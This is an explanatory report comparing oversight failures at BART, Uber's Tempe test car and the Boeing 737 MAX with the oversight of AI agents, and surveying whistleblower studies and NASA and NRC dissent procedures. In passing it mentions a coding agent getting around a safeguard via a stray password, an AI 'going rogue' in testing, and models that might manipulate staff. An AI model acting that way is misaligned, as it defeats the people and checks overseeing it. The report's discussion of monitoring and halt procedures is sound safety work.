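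### Who knew about the speed commands

Hickman describes a 1971 hazard analysis of the control equipment, which found that a train could receive a higher speed command than intended. The consortium had not followed this up by the time of the accident. The three engineers apparently had not foreseen this danger. They had complained mainly about reliability, testing and the lack of anyone in charge of the system as a whole, and later inquiries broadly confirmed their concerns. Anyone who had read both their memos and the hazard analysis would have had good reason to test the speed commands before opening day, but by then none of the cars had gone through a complete test of the train control.

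The engineers reached BART's board, which could have postponed the opening. The California Public Utilities Commission had even clearer authority to act. *Public Utilities Commission Review of Rapid Transit Safety* (Cooney and McCleary, 1977) explains that the commission could order any change at BART that safety required, a power that regulators in most other American cities lacked. An acceptance test showed that the control system sometimes failed to detect trains, so before the opening the commission ordered BART to keep trains apart by a manual procedure. This order restricted the system's autonomy more than anything the three engineers achieved. But it did not address wrong speed commands, and the commission's staff worked on BART only part-time and knew little about rapid transit.

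The employee in a BART cab was not well equipped to catch a fault in the automatic controls. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), a study for Congress, says the human's role is to monitor the machine and act as "the ultimate safety backup". But BART's console originally showed only the train's actual speed, not the speed the system had commanded. BART later added the commanded speed as a second digital number, although people find it hard to compare two changing numbers. On a line near Philadelphia, every operator drove one trip a day by hand to stay in practice for the backup role.

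BART's designers had also relied on fail-safe equipment, which is meant to stop or slow a train when a part breaks. At Fremont, a broken part made the train speed up instead. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, studied the accident in *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973) and recommended abandoning the fail-safe concept for a more organised approach to safety.

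### IEEE's brief and what the code added

NSPE's code already required engineers to report dangers to "the proper authority", and Bruder, a member of the California Society of Professional Engineers, telephoned its president shortly before the board meeting. After the dismissals, members of the society investigated, failed to get a hearing from BART's general manager, and sent a report to the State Senate in June 1972. The report led to an inquiry by the legislature, which published its findings in November, a month after the accident.

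The engineers' opponents also invoked a code of ethics. Some officers of the California society, including the president who had first taken up the case, charged the local chapter with unethical conduct under a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and praised the chapter. But Unger says the society then dropped out of the affair, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the firms in the consortium.

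The three engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 IEEE filed an amicus brief, a submission from an organisation that is not a party to the case. The brief took no position on the facts but asked the court to hold that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten term to protect public safety, so that an employer who fires an engineer for protecting the public breaks the contract. Soon afterwards BART offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000. The engineers were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. They accepted, so the court never ruled on IEEE's argument. The brief may have prompted the offer, but the timing alone can't show this.

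In 1978 IEEE created a procedure for engineers to ask for help if an employer punished them for following its code of ethics. By then the three BART engineers had rebuilt their careers, which took between one and two years. The engineers had gained allies, an inquiry and a legal brief through the code, but all of the practical help came after they had lost their jobs and too late to protect the passengers at Fremont.

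The commission had more effect on how the trains ran. After the accident it assigned two people to BART full-time, and by 1977 it had eight authorised positions. When BART wanted to run trains closer together, it had to prove to the commission that the change was safe. Cooney and McCleary write that the burden of proof was entirely BART's. Thiokol's managers lost sight of the same rule before the Challenger launch.

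### Uber's test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

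Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber's developers worried that false alarms would make it slam on its brakes for nothing, so they had decided that the software should suppress hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency. The delay allowed time for a check or for the human operator to take over. After that second, the car braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently and sounded an alarm. In Tempe the second ended 0.2 seconds before impact.

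Some arithmetic shows what the delay cost. At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, a car covers about 21.5 metres in 1.2 seconds. If hard braking on a dry road takes off 7 metres per second every second, braking at once would have reduced the speed at impact to

√(17.9² − 2 × 7 × 21.5) ≈ 4.4 metres per second,

or about 10 mph. If the brakes needed 0.3 seconds to take hold, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph. It actually hit her at 39 mph. The collision was probably unavoidable by then, but she would have had a much better chance of surviving it.

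The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the computer was driving. Uber said the two systems were incompatible, according to Streetsblog USA. That left the operator as the only quick safeguard, and she was watching a video on her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, while Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two. The second operator had handled much of the record-keeping and would presumably also have noticed that the first was watching a video.

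The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, among the contributing causes. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the one-second delay was still tolerable after Uber went from two operators to one.

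### Robbie Miller's email

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed several of its executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, reported the email in December 2018. Miller wrote that the test cars were routinely in accidents, that in February a car had been damaged nearly every other day, and that Uber seemed not to have properly vetted or trained several of its operators. He also wrote that a car had swerved onto a pavement in Pittsburgh the previous November, and that colleagues had more or less ignored the incident until he pressed them.

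So a manager had reported at least part of the danger to people who could have grounded the cars the same day. He warned them about the operators and about incidents that had been neglected, while the developers who had introduced the braking delay presumably knew about the delay. It was acceptable only if the operator was attentive, and Miller was saying that Uber could not count on its operators. An executive who knew both things would have had a strong case for stopping the tests. But the car hit Herzberg only five days after Miller's email, and the executives might still have been considering it. The record doesn't show that they had rejected it.

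A code would have added little in Miller's case, since he had already reported the signs of danger to the appropriate people, as ACM's code asks. NSPE's rule about going to an outside authority applies once somebody overrules the engineer, and it isn't clear that anybody overruled Miller. Arizona also had no agency that reviewed the safety of such tests in advance, and the NTSB counted the state's weak oversight as a factor in the crash. A code might have mattered more to the developers who designed the delay. Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code would have required them to have a well-founded belief that the car was safe with one operator, which is hard to have without measuring how often operators look away.

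After the crash, Uber made changes that the email had not prompted. It stopped testing on public roads, closed its Arizona programme, and resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with two operators in each car. It removed the one-second delay and found a way to keep the Volvo's own braking switched on. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have started to brake for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. That is encouraging, but any developer can make software handle a crash whose details it already knows.

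The law changed less. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to make companies submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, according to the agency's reply (NHTSA, 2020). In 2021 NHTSA began requiring crash reports, which come too late to prevent the first crash. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The only criminal penalty went to the operator, who had the least say over the system's autonomy and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

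### What the 737 MAX's software did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down, without any command from the pilots, by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

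MCAS originally required two signals to activate, one from the sensor and one showing strong forces on the aircraft, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to slower flight, dropped the force signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two of the sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds later.

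If a sensor gave a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours and the fleet flew a million hours a year (both numbers are invented), MCAS would push the nose down by mistake about ten times a year. If MCAS acted only when both sensors agreed, and they failed independently, both would have to fail in the same hour, which would happen about once in 10,000 years. Real sensors can fail together, in ice for example, but the second sensor was already on the aircraft and would have cost little to use.

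On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The day before, a different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, reportedly with help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit. On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

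The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, for permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was needed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated these decisions, and its 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that key FAA officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

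### Objections inside Boeing

The House report shows that some Boeing employees had identified the main weaknesses of MCAS years before the crashes. In December 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Others raised concerns about false readings and repeated activations. The committee concluded that Boeing had dismissed these concerns or dealt with them inadequately. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing nevertheless assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds.

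In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Between the Lion Air crash and the second crash, he wrote to the chief executive and then to the board. Boeing kept the line running, which shows that an employee could take an objection to the top of the company without changing anything. Pierson's concern was workmanship, not MCAS, so listening to him would not necessarily have prevented the crashes.

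The Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank filed an internal ethics complaint on 29 April 2019, six months after the first 737 MAX crash and 50 days after the second, so it could not have prevented either. In the complaint, which The Seattle Times reported that October, he wrote that managers had turned down a system he had worked on around 2014 because of its cost and the training it might require. The system would have calculated airspeed from several sources and could have exposed a faulty sensor, though it is uncertain whether it would have stopped MCAS from acting. If his account is right, he had objected in time through normal design work, but Boeing had treated his proposal as an optional feature.

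### Employees who certified for the regulator

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it lets some of Boeing's own employees, called authorised representatives, check compliance with safety rules on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. The representatives had a form of sign-off authority, but Boeing managers decided their pay and promotion.

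In a 2016 Boeing survey of the representatives, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House report. The survey was not specifically about the MAX, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. Even so, sign-off authority is a much weaker safeguard if nearly a third of the people who hold it are afraid to report interference.

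Four of the representatives knew that the test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in the simulator, and none told the FAA. So people at Boeing knew about the danger before the MAX entered service, but the knowledge stayed within the company, even though part of the representatives' job was to act for the regulator.

Of the three cases, a code could have helped most with the 737 MAX. If engineers had followed NSPE's rule on complete reports, the FAA would have seen the ten-second result. A code would have been less help to the engineer who asked about the single sensor. Nobody formally overruled that engineer, and accepting a colleague's reassuring answer would comply with most of the codes. Clause 1.03 is stricter because it requires a well-founded belief, and an untested reassurance is a poor basis for one. But a representative who kept quiet because she feared a manager would not necessarily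 speak up because of a code from a society she might not belong to.

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 45-year life if nobody fixed the software, an average of one every three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The United States then grounded the MAX for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

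### Autonomy and oversight in AI agents

The machines in these cases were much simpler than an AI agent, but their developers made decisions that an AI developer also has to make.

| Case | What the machine did alone | Who watched it | What the watcher lacked | A similar decision about an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Set the train's speed | One operator in the cab | The speed that the system had commanded | Showing reviewers the agent's actions but not its instructions or plan |
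| Uber | Drove, and delayed hard braking | One operator, earlier two | Attention, and a colleague | Turning off approval prompts because of false alarms, and cutting the number of reviewers |
| 737 MAX | Pushed the nose down, repeatedly | Two pilots | Any knowledge of the system | Widening an agent's permissions without telling customers |

In the approval-prompt example, the manager may say that the prompts are unnecessary because a team watches the logs. The head of that team may have agreed to a small staff because the prompts would catch most problems. These two decisions conflict, much as Uber's delay conflicted with its cut to one operator. Somebody has to approve autonomy and oversight together, and approve them again whenever either changes.

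MCAS shows the danger of making small changes to a system after assessing it. Boeing first assessed a version that had limited power and needed two signals to activate, then made it four times as powerful and let it act on one signal. A developer may similarly approve an AI agent to read files, later let it edit them and then run commands, while still relying on the tests from the first release.

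Many developers would like an AI equivalent of the second sensor, with one model checking another's actions, because people are slow and expensive. That helps if the two models fail independently. But a copy of the same model, or one with similar training, may overlook the same dangerous action, much as two sensors can freeze in the same cloud. The one-in-10,000-years figure for the aircraft holds only if the sensors fail independently, and a developer would have to measure how often its two models make the same mistake before claiming anything similar.

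People who monitor automated systems also need active tasks to stay attentive. An Uber operator could sit through many hours without an emergency, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless commands a day will probably stop reading them. The daily manual trip on the Philadelphia line suggests a remedy. A developer could insert deliberately dangerous requests among the real ones and record how many the reviewer catches. If reviewers catch only half, the approval prompts are a much weaker safeguard than they appear, which strengthens the manager's case for removing them.

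Boeing's representatives resemble employees of an AI company who test the safety of its models. These employees may have the power to delay a release, but they still depend on managers who want to ship. An anonymous survey like Boeing's would be a cheap way to find out whether they feel free to use that power. However, Boeing had its survey results two years before the first crash, and they led to little improvement.

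### Where the comparison fails

Engineers can measure how quickly a car stops and how much force a stabiliser exerts. Aviation also has a numerical standard, under which a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI agents have no such standard, but safety was also hard to quantify for BART and the 737 MAX. Cooney and McCleary doubted that anyone could set an acceptable probability of collision for BART, and asked instead for high confidence based on a systematic analysis. Boeing's numbers appeared acceptable because the company assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

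California's Public Utilities Commission could forbid BART to change its service, and the FAA could ground every MAX in the country, but no American agency has to approve a coding agent before its release. Uber's position in Arizona was closer to that of an AI developer, since the company largely decided when its cars were ready for the road. Even so, people outside Uber know what happened in the 5.6 seconds before the crash only because the NTSB could obtain the car's data and publish its findings. No permanent body like the NTSB investigates accidents involving AI agents, so outsiders may never learn that an engineer had objected before an accident, or that there had been an accident at all.

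AI agents also fail differently from these earlier systems. MCAS did exactly what its designers had specified, and BART's train followed a faulty signal. An agent chooses its own steps, so its developer may be unable to list in advance what it could do wrong, or to reproduce a mistake afterwards. It may also get around a safeguard to complete its task, as the coding agent did with the stray password. Hazard analyses like the one that found the problem with BART's speed commands will therefore miss more when engineers apply them to agents.

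In one respect, comparing AI agents with these systems makes the agents look harder to oversee than they are. A car travelling at 40 mph has to brake without waiting for permission, and Uber's operator would have had a few seconds at most, whereas a coding agent can wait until morning for approval to delete a folder. The delay slows the developer and frustrates customers a little, but it hurts nobody. A company that removes approval prompts therefore gives up a kind of control that the people in the train, the car and the cockpit never had.

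## Collected whistleblower cases and formal dissent procedures

Most of the objectors at Thiokol, OceanGate and Boeing became known because of accidents, so their treatment may not have been typical. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a broader group of whistleblowers, drawn at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The 30 cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between one and a half and three hours reading about each case, mostly in interviews and news reports.

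### Thirty whistleblowers

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) acted partly for moral reasons, although at least ten also held a grudge and eight had some hope of money. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Half of the 30 made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to someone outside it.

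The ranges reflect missing information. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 17 cases and apparently could not tell in three others, so the share in their sample is between 17 and 20 out of 30. The ranges don't include sampling error, which is larger. With both included, the share across the two lists could be from about 39% to 81%.

The lists favour famous cases. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to named whistleblowers making better news stories. They also say that the sample contains only successful reports, because the public rarely hears about the others. This slightly overstates the reports' success, since OSHA never investigated one of the 30, David Lochridge's complaint about the Titan submersible. Only about a fifth of the cases concern safety violations, and the most common industry is intelligence, which has its own secrecy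 laws.

The sample is therefore good evidence that people who go public often suffer for it, but it can't show how often a warning prevents harm. Beri and Baker also don't report whether a professional code influenced anyone.

### How common retaliation is

Surveys of ordinary employees find much less retaliation. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees in 2010. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed that others knew it, about a third said they had experienced reprisals or threats. In a 2013 survey of more than 6,000 private-sector employees by the Ethics Resource Center, an American research group, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. By contrast, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that in 82% of the cases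 with a named employee whistleblower, that person claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

These results are compatible. Suppose 21% of all employees who report something suffer retaliation, and that they are six times as likely as the others to end up on a public list. About 61% of the people on the list will then have suffered retaliation, close to the figure in Beri and Baker's sample. Retaliation could lead to publicity, because an employee who has lost her job has less reason to stay quiet, and publicity could lead to retaliation, because an employer has more reason to punish somebody who has talked to a newspaper. An engineer who tells her manager that the tests look bad probably faces a risk closer to the surveys' figures than to those from the famous cases.

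Reporting to an outside body is also a slow way to change a decision. Beri and Baker note that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, or roughly one award for every 530 tips. However, many awards concern tips from earlier years, and a tip can be useful without earning one. In the 30 cases, the wrongdoing typically went on for about three years. An employer that takes the first report seriously could act much sooner. Two American agencies, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have written procedures meant to make sure that managers take such reports seriously.

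### Columbia: three requests for photographs

NASA adopted its dissent procedure after losing a second shuttle. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers who studied the launch films the next day could see the strike but not the damage. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers and contractors had tried three times to have the Defense Department photograph the wing in orbit.

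The head of the group that studied the launch films was the first to ask for pictures of the space shuttle Columbia in orbit. Several days later, a manager at the shuttle's main contractor telephoned a NASA official with the same request. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who jointly led the team assessing the damage, emailed his engineering managers to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help. NASA officials had already approached the Defense Department when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures. She asked other managers but not Rocha's team, found nobody who had one, and had the request withdrawn.

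Rocha's team then learned that it had to show a "mandatory" need for pictures, which was hard without having seen the damage. The Board noticed the same reversal of the burden of proof that Thiokol's managers had faced 17 years earlier. Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

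Rocha asked for far less than Boisjoly had. He wanted information, and because the shuttle had already launched, managers could provide it without giving up a schedule. The photographs might have saved the crew, because NASA later told the Board that another shuttle could have attempted a rescue if managers had understood the damage within about the first week. The procedures of the time allowed Ham to drop a safety request without hearing from the people who had made it.

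### NASA's technical authority

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements, decide on every waiver of them, and be funded by headquarters instead of the shuttle programme. NASA set one up and in 2006 reorganised it into separate lines for engineering, safety and health. Programme managers still control the budget and schedule, but to waive a technical requirement or accept a safety risk they need the agreement of a technical authority. That person's pay and promotion are decided outside the programme, a protection that Boeing's authorised representatives lacked.

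NASA's rules also let anyone on a project agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or file a dissenting opinion. After a dissent, both sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of both the programme and the technical authority, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. The higher levels should, "whenever possible", settle the dispute before anyone carries out the decision. But the project can go ahead during the dispute if the programme manager thinks it best and the next level knows. A determined manager could therefore carry out the decision before the appeal ends, making its outcome irrelevant.

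The new arrangement had an early test in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off parts of the tank that NASA had not yet redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery flew safely. Unlike the shuttle programme's manager in 1986, Griffin heard the objection from the people who made it and had to answer for rejecting it. NASA had also begun to inspect the shuttle's wings on every flight, so engineers no longer had to make a case for taking pictures of them.

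### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States, has a more detailed process for its own staff. A differing professional opinion is a written objection to a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. In its current directive, NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

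1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with her supervisor or with the managers responsible for the position.
2. If that fails, she submits a form with her view, its importance for safety, the likely consequences if the agency ignores it, and possible alternatives. A manager can submit it for her as a surrogate if she wants to keep her name out of it.
3. A programme manager screens the form, normally within ten business days, and may spend another ten looking for a quick agreement.
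4. The agency appoints a panel, usually of three people, one of them from a list that she can supply. The chair normally comes from a different office, and nobody on the panel should have authority over her. People who helped to form the disputed position should stay off it where possible.
5. The panel agrees with her on a summary of the issues, studies the records, interviews people and reports within 75 business days.
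6. The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision within 30 business days and gives written reasons. The panel's advice is not binding.
7. She has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can't appeal. The agency aims to decide within 77 business days, and that decision is final.

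The process sensibly bars the panel from considering her motives or qualifications, and lets her check that it has understood her before it starts work. Its weakest point is the sixth step, where the final judge is often the person whose office she is criticising. She also cannot refuse the tasks that follow from the decision, even if she still disagrees with it.

The process is also slow. The goal for a first decision is 135 business days, or about six months, and an employee who uses the whole appeal period may wait more than ten months. NRC (2002) presented a review panel's advice to introduce appeals and keep to a maximum of 120 days. The agency now allows appeals, but it has lengthened its time goal.

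*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how one of two emergency diesel generators serving a reactor at Palo Verde, in Arizona, exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for only ten days without it. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed, and at least one member of its staff filed a differing opinion. On the present timetable, a decision on that opinion would be due months after the 62 days had ended.

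The agency's separate "non-concurrence" process covers positions that are still in draft, so it is closer to what an engineer needs before a release. According to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review of both processes, the official signing the document could still go ahead before anyone had finished evaluating the objection if there was a "compelling reason".

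### What staff think of the process

Harrison gathered more than 400 concerns from earlier surveys, interviews and written comments. Employees who had filed objections worried mostly that the processes were ineffective, while the managers who decided on the objections worried about the staff hours they required. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay, but Harrison could not use it to test the other complaints or show whether the reviews were fair. The agency later adopted several of the review's suggestions, including the early attempt to reach a quick agreement.

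Staff who file formal objections often think doing so has hurt them. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of NRC staff who had objected. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt left out of work activities, and 25% thought they had missed a promotion because they objected. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The NRC's inspector general confirmed several of the claims about poor reviews. Still, people who lost an argument are likely to judge the process harshly, and few people use it. In the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the agency withheld past objectors' answers to a confidential survey because the group was so small that readers might have identified them.

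Colleagues who have never filed an objection seem reluctant too. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, only 15% of the NRC's workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. In 2015, 13% said that fear of reprisal would keep them from disclosing a suspected legal violation. The Union of Concerned Scientists is an advocacy group that has long criticised the agency, and the 15% may leave out people who would rather just talk to their manager. The 13% is harder to discount. According to the same report, the NRC has intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers feared retaliation.

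The agency examined this fear in a study released in 2018. The study's author, Renee Pedersen, had run the dissent programmes for many years, according to Lochbaum (2018), *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The study's summary is more cautious than Lochbaum's title. The data indicated that perceived reprisals may keep people from speaking up, but did not show conclusively that reprisals were pervasive or the environment chilled. Pedersen's study gives perception as much weight as fact, because even a false story about a colleague's ruined career can silence an office. This seems right for a safety procedure, although it also means that good rules alone won't bring in more objections.

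The share of objections that changed a decision matters most for deployment decisions, but none of these figures measures it. NASA's process is no easier to judge, since Harrison found that the agency measured it only through questions in safety culture surveys. An outsider could estimate the share for the NRC from its published case files, but objectors who agree to publication may differ from those who don't.

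### Bringing the procedures to AI developers

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal to copy the NRC's process. The proposal is for a hypothetical project in which the United States government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Technical staff, including contractors, could file dissents with a panel drawn from the project's internal auditors. They could stay anonymous by using a surrogate, and they could appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the channel to resolve disputes, unlike channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement and hardly oblige them to respond.

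She also proposes a much faster way to halt a training run, modelled partly on Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Any member of the technical staff could have a run halted by telling one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before a model gained access to more systems, data or computing power, the project's board would have to approve the step by a supermajority and have a written argument, with evidence, that it was safe. This rule is closest to the decisions about autonomy in the coding-agent example, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to widen the agent's permissions.

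In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and called for AI companies to learn from nuclear plants. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his essay in The Atlantic. Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived "by trial and error" but that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models.

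As Constantin reports it, Robinson's proposal concerns how companies plan and build, not how they handle dissent. The two are connected because a backup only helps if people are allowed to say that it has failed. But the NRC's process belongs to the regulator, whose staff use it to challenge the regulator's own decisions. A developer that copied it would be running it inside a company that earns money from the disputed release. Nuclear plants also answer to an agency that can shut them down. Harrison compared the NRC's procedures with those of four other organisations, of which only the drug maker Pfizer was a company. Pfizer's channels concentrated on whether someone had broken a rule, which is too narrow for an engineer who thinks a permitted release is unsafe.

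### Delay, leaks and objections that change nothing

A process that takes six months would be useless to an engineer who objects to a release due on Friday. If the release had to wait for the process to finish, managers would soon find reasons not to accept her form. A short automatic pause would delay work much less. Suppose 200 people can halt a training run, and each does so needlessly once every two years, which makes 100 needless halts a year. The company would lose about 1% of its training time if each halt lasted an hour, and about 27% if each lasted a day. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone could also use this power for sabotage, and suggests an alternative in which staff can only request a pause and a separate team must consider the request quickly. That would reduce the risk of sabotage, but the team could refuse the request.

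Leaks are also a risk, because a panel has to see test results and perhaps security weaknesses. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine a similar problem in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, which proposes that outside reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and they recommend limiting what reviewers can see and recording which files they open. A panel of employees poses a smaller risk, since its members already work for the company. Refusing to hear an objection can also cause leaks, and the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's collection tended to report internally first and externally later. The collection probably exaggerates this pattern, since employees who were satisfied with an internal answer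 rarely become famous.

The hardest objection to answer is that such procedures record dissent without changing anything. Harrison's interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC would keep its processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. Such a hearing has some value to the employee, but it doesn't make the people who live near a reactor any safer. A company could even benefit from an ineffective procedure by citing it as proof that it listens, while its engineers use up their energy on forms.

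Written reasons make this somewhat harder. According to Harrison's comparison, a Food and Drug Administration official who decides against a recommendation must explain why in a memo. A similar rule for the approval prompts would require the product manager to sign a statement explaining why the bad sessions are acceptable. He might sign it without hesitation, though people are more careful when their name is on a document that an investigator could read after an accident. The rule would work better if the release had to wait up to two days for someone outside the product team to read the engineer's test results and answer her.

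## Licences, sanctions and employment law behind a code

In the United States, the consequences for a product manager or company that ignores an engineer's code of ethics depend on state licensing boards, professional societies, and the courts that hear wrongful dismissal claims. None of these has much power over companies that build AI. Since 2025, however, legislators have written rules specifically for employees who work on AI, and these protect some objections whether or not a code supports them.

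### Engineering licences and the industrial exemption

Every American state licenses engineers, beginning with Wyoming in 1907. A candidate normally has to earn an accredited degree, gain about four years' experience and pass two exams. State boards can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who breaks their rules of conduct, and many of those rules repeat the paramount clause. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988 and ruled that an engineer who seals a drawing is responsible for it even if someone else did the calculations.

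Most engineers never need a licence, because most states exempt those who work on their own employer's products. By common estimates, only about a fifth of American engineers are licensed. California exempts employees of manufacturing, "research and development" and other industrial corporations, except in civil engineering. The technical staff of an AI developer fit that description almost exactly.

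A legislature can narrow the exemption quickly after an accident. In September 2018, far too much pressure in gas pipes north of Boston caused fires and explosions that killed one person. The NTSB found that the gas company's plans had overlooked the sensors that controlled the pressure, and that no licensed engineer had reviewed them. It recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption for such work, and the state did so within two months. Gas projects there now need a licensed engineer's approval, which in effect gives those engineers sign-off authority.

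The national council of state licensing boards offered a licensing exam for software engineers from April 2013 to April 2019. By March 2018 it had held the exam five times, for a total of 81 candidates. Hardly any employer required the licence and the exemption made it unnecessary, so the low numbers don't show that software engineers opposed licensing.

### What ACM, IEEE and AAAI can do

ACM can suspend or expel a member who breaks its code, or bar the member from its conferences and publications. Under AAAI's code, violations are likewise inconsistent with membership. These penalties matter to a researcher who needs to publish. A product manager, who may not be a member at all, would lose at most a membership that costs roughly $100 a year. The cases that become public seem to concern mostly plagiarism, peer review and harassment.

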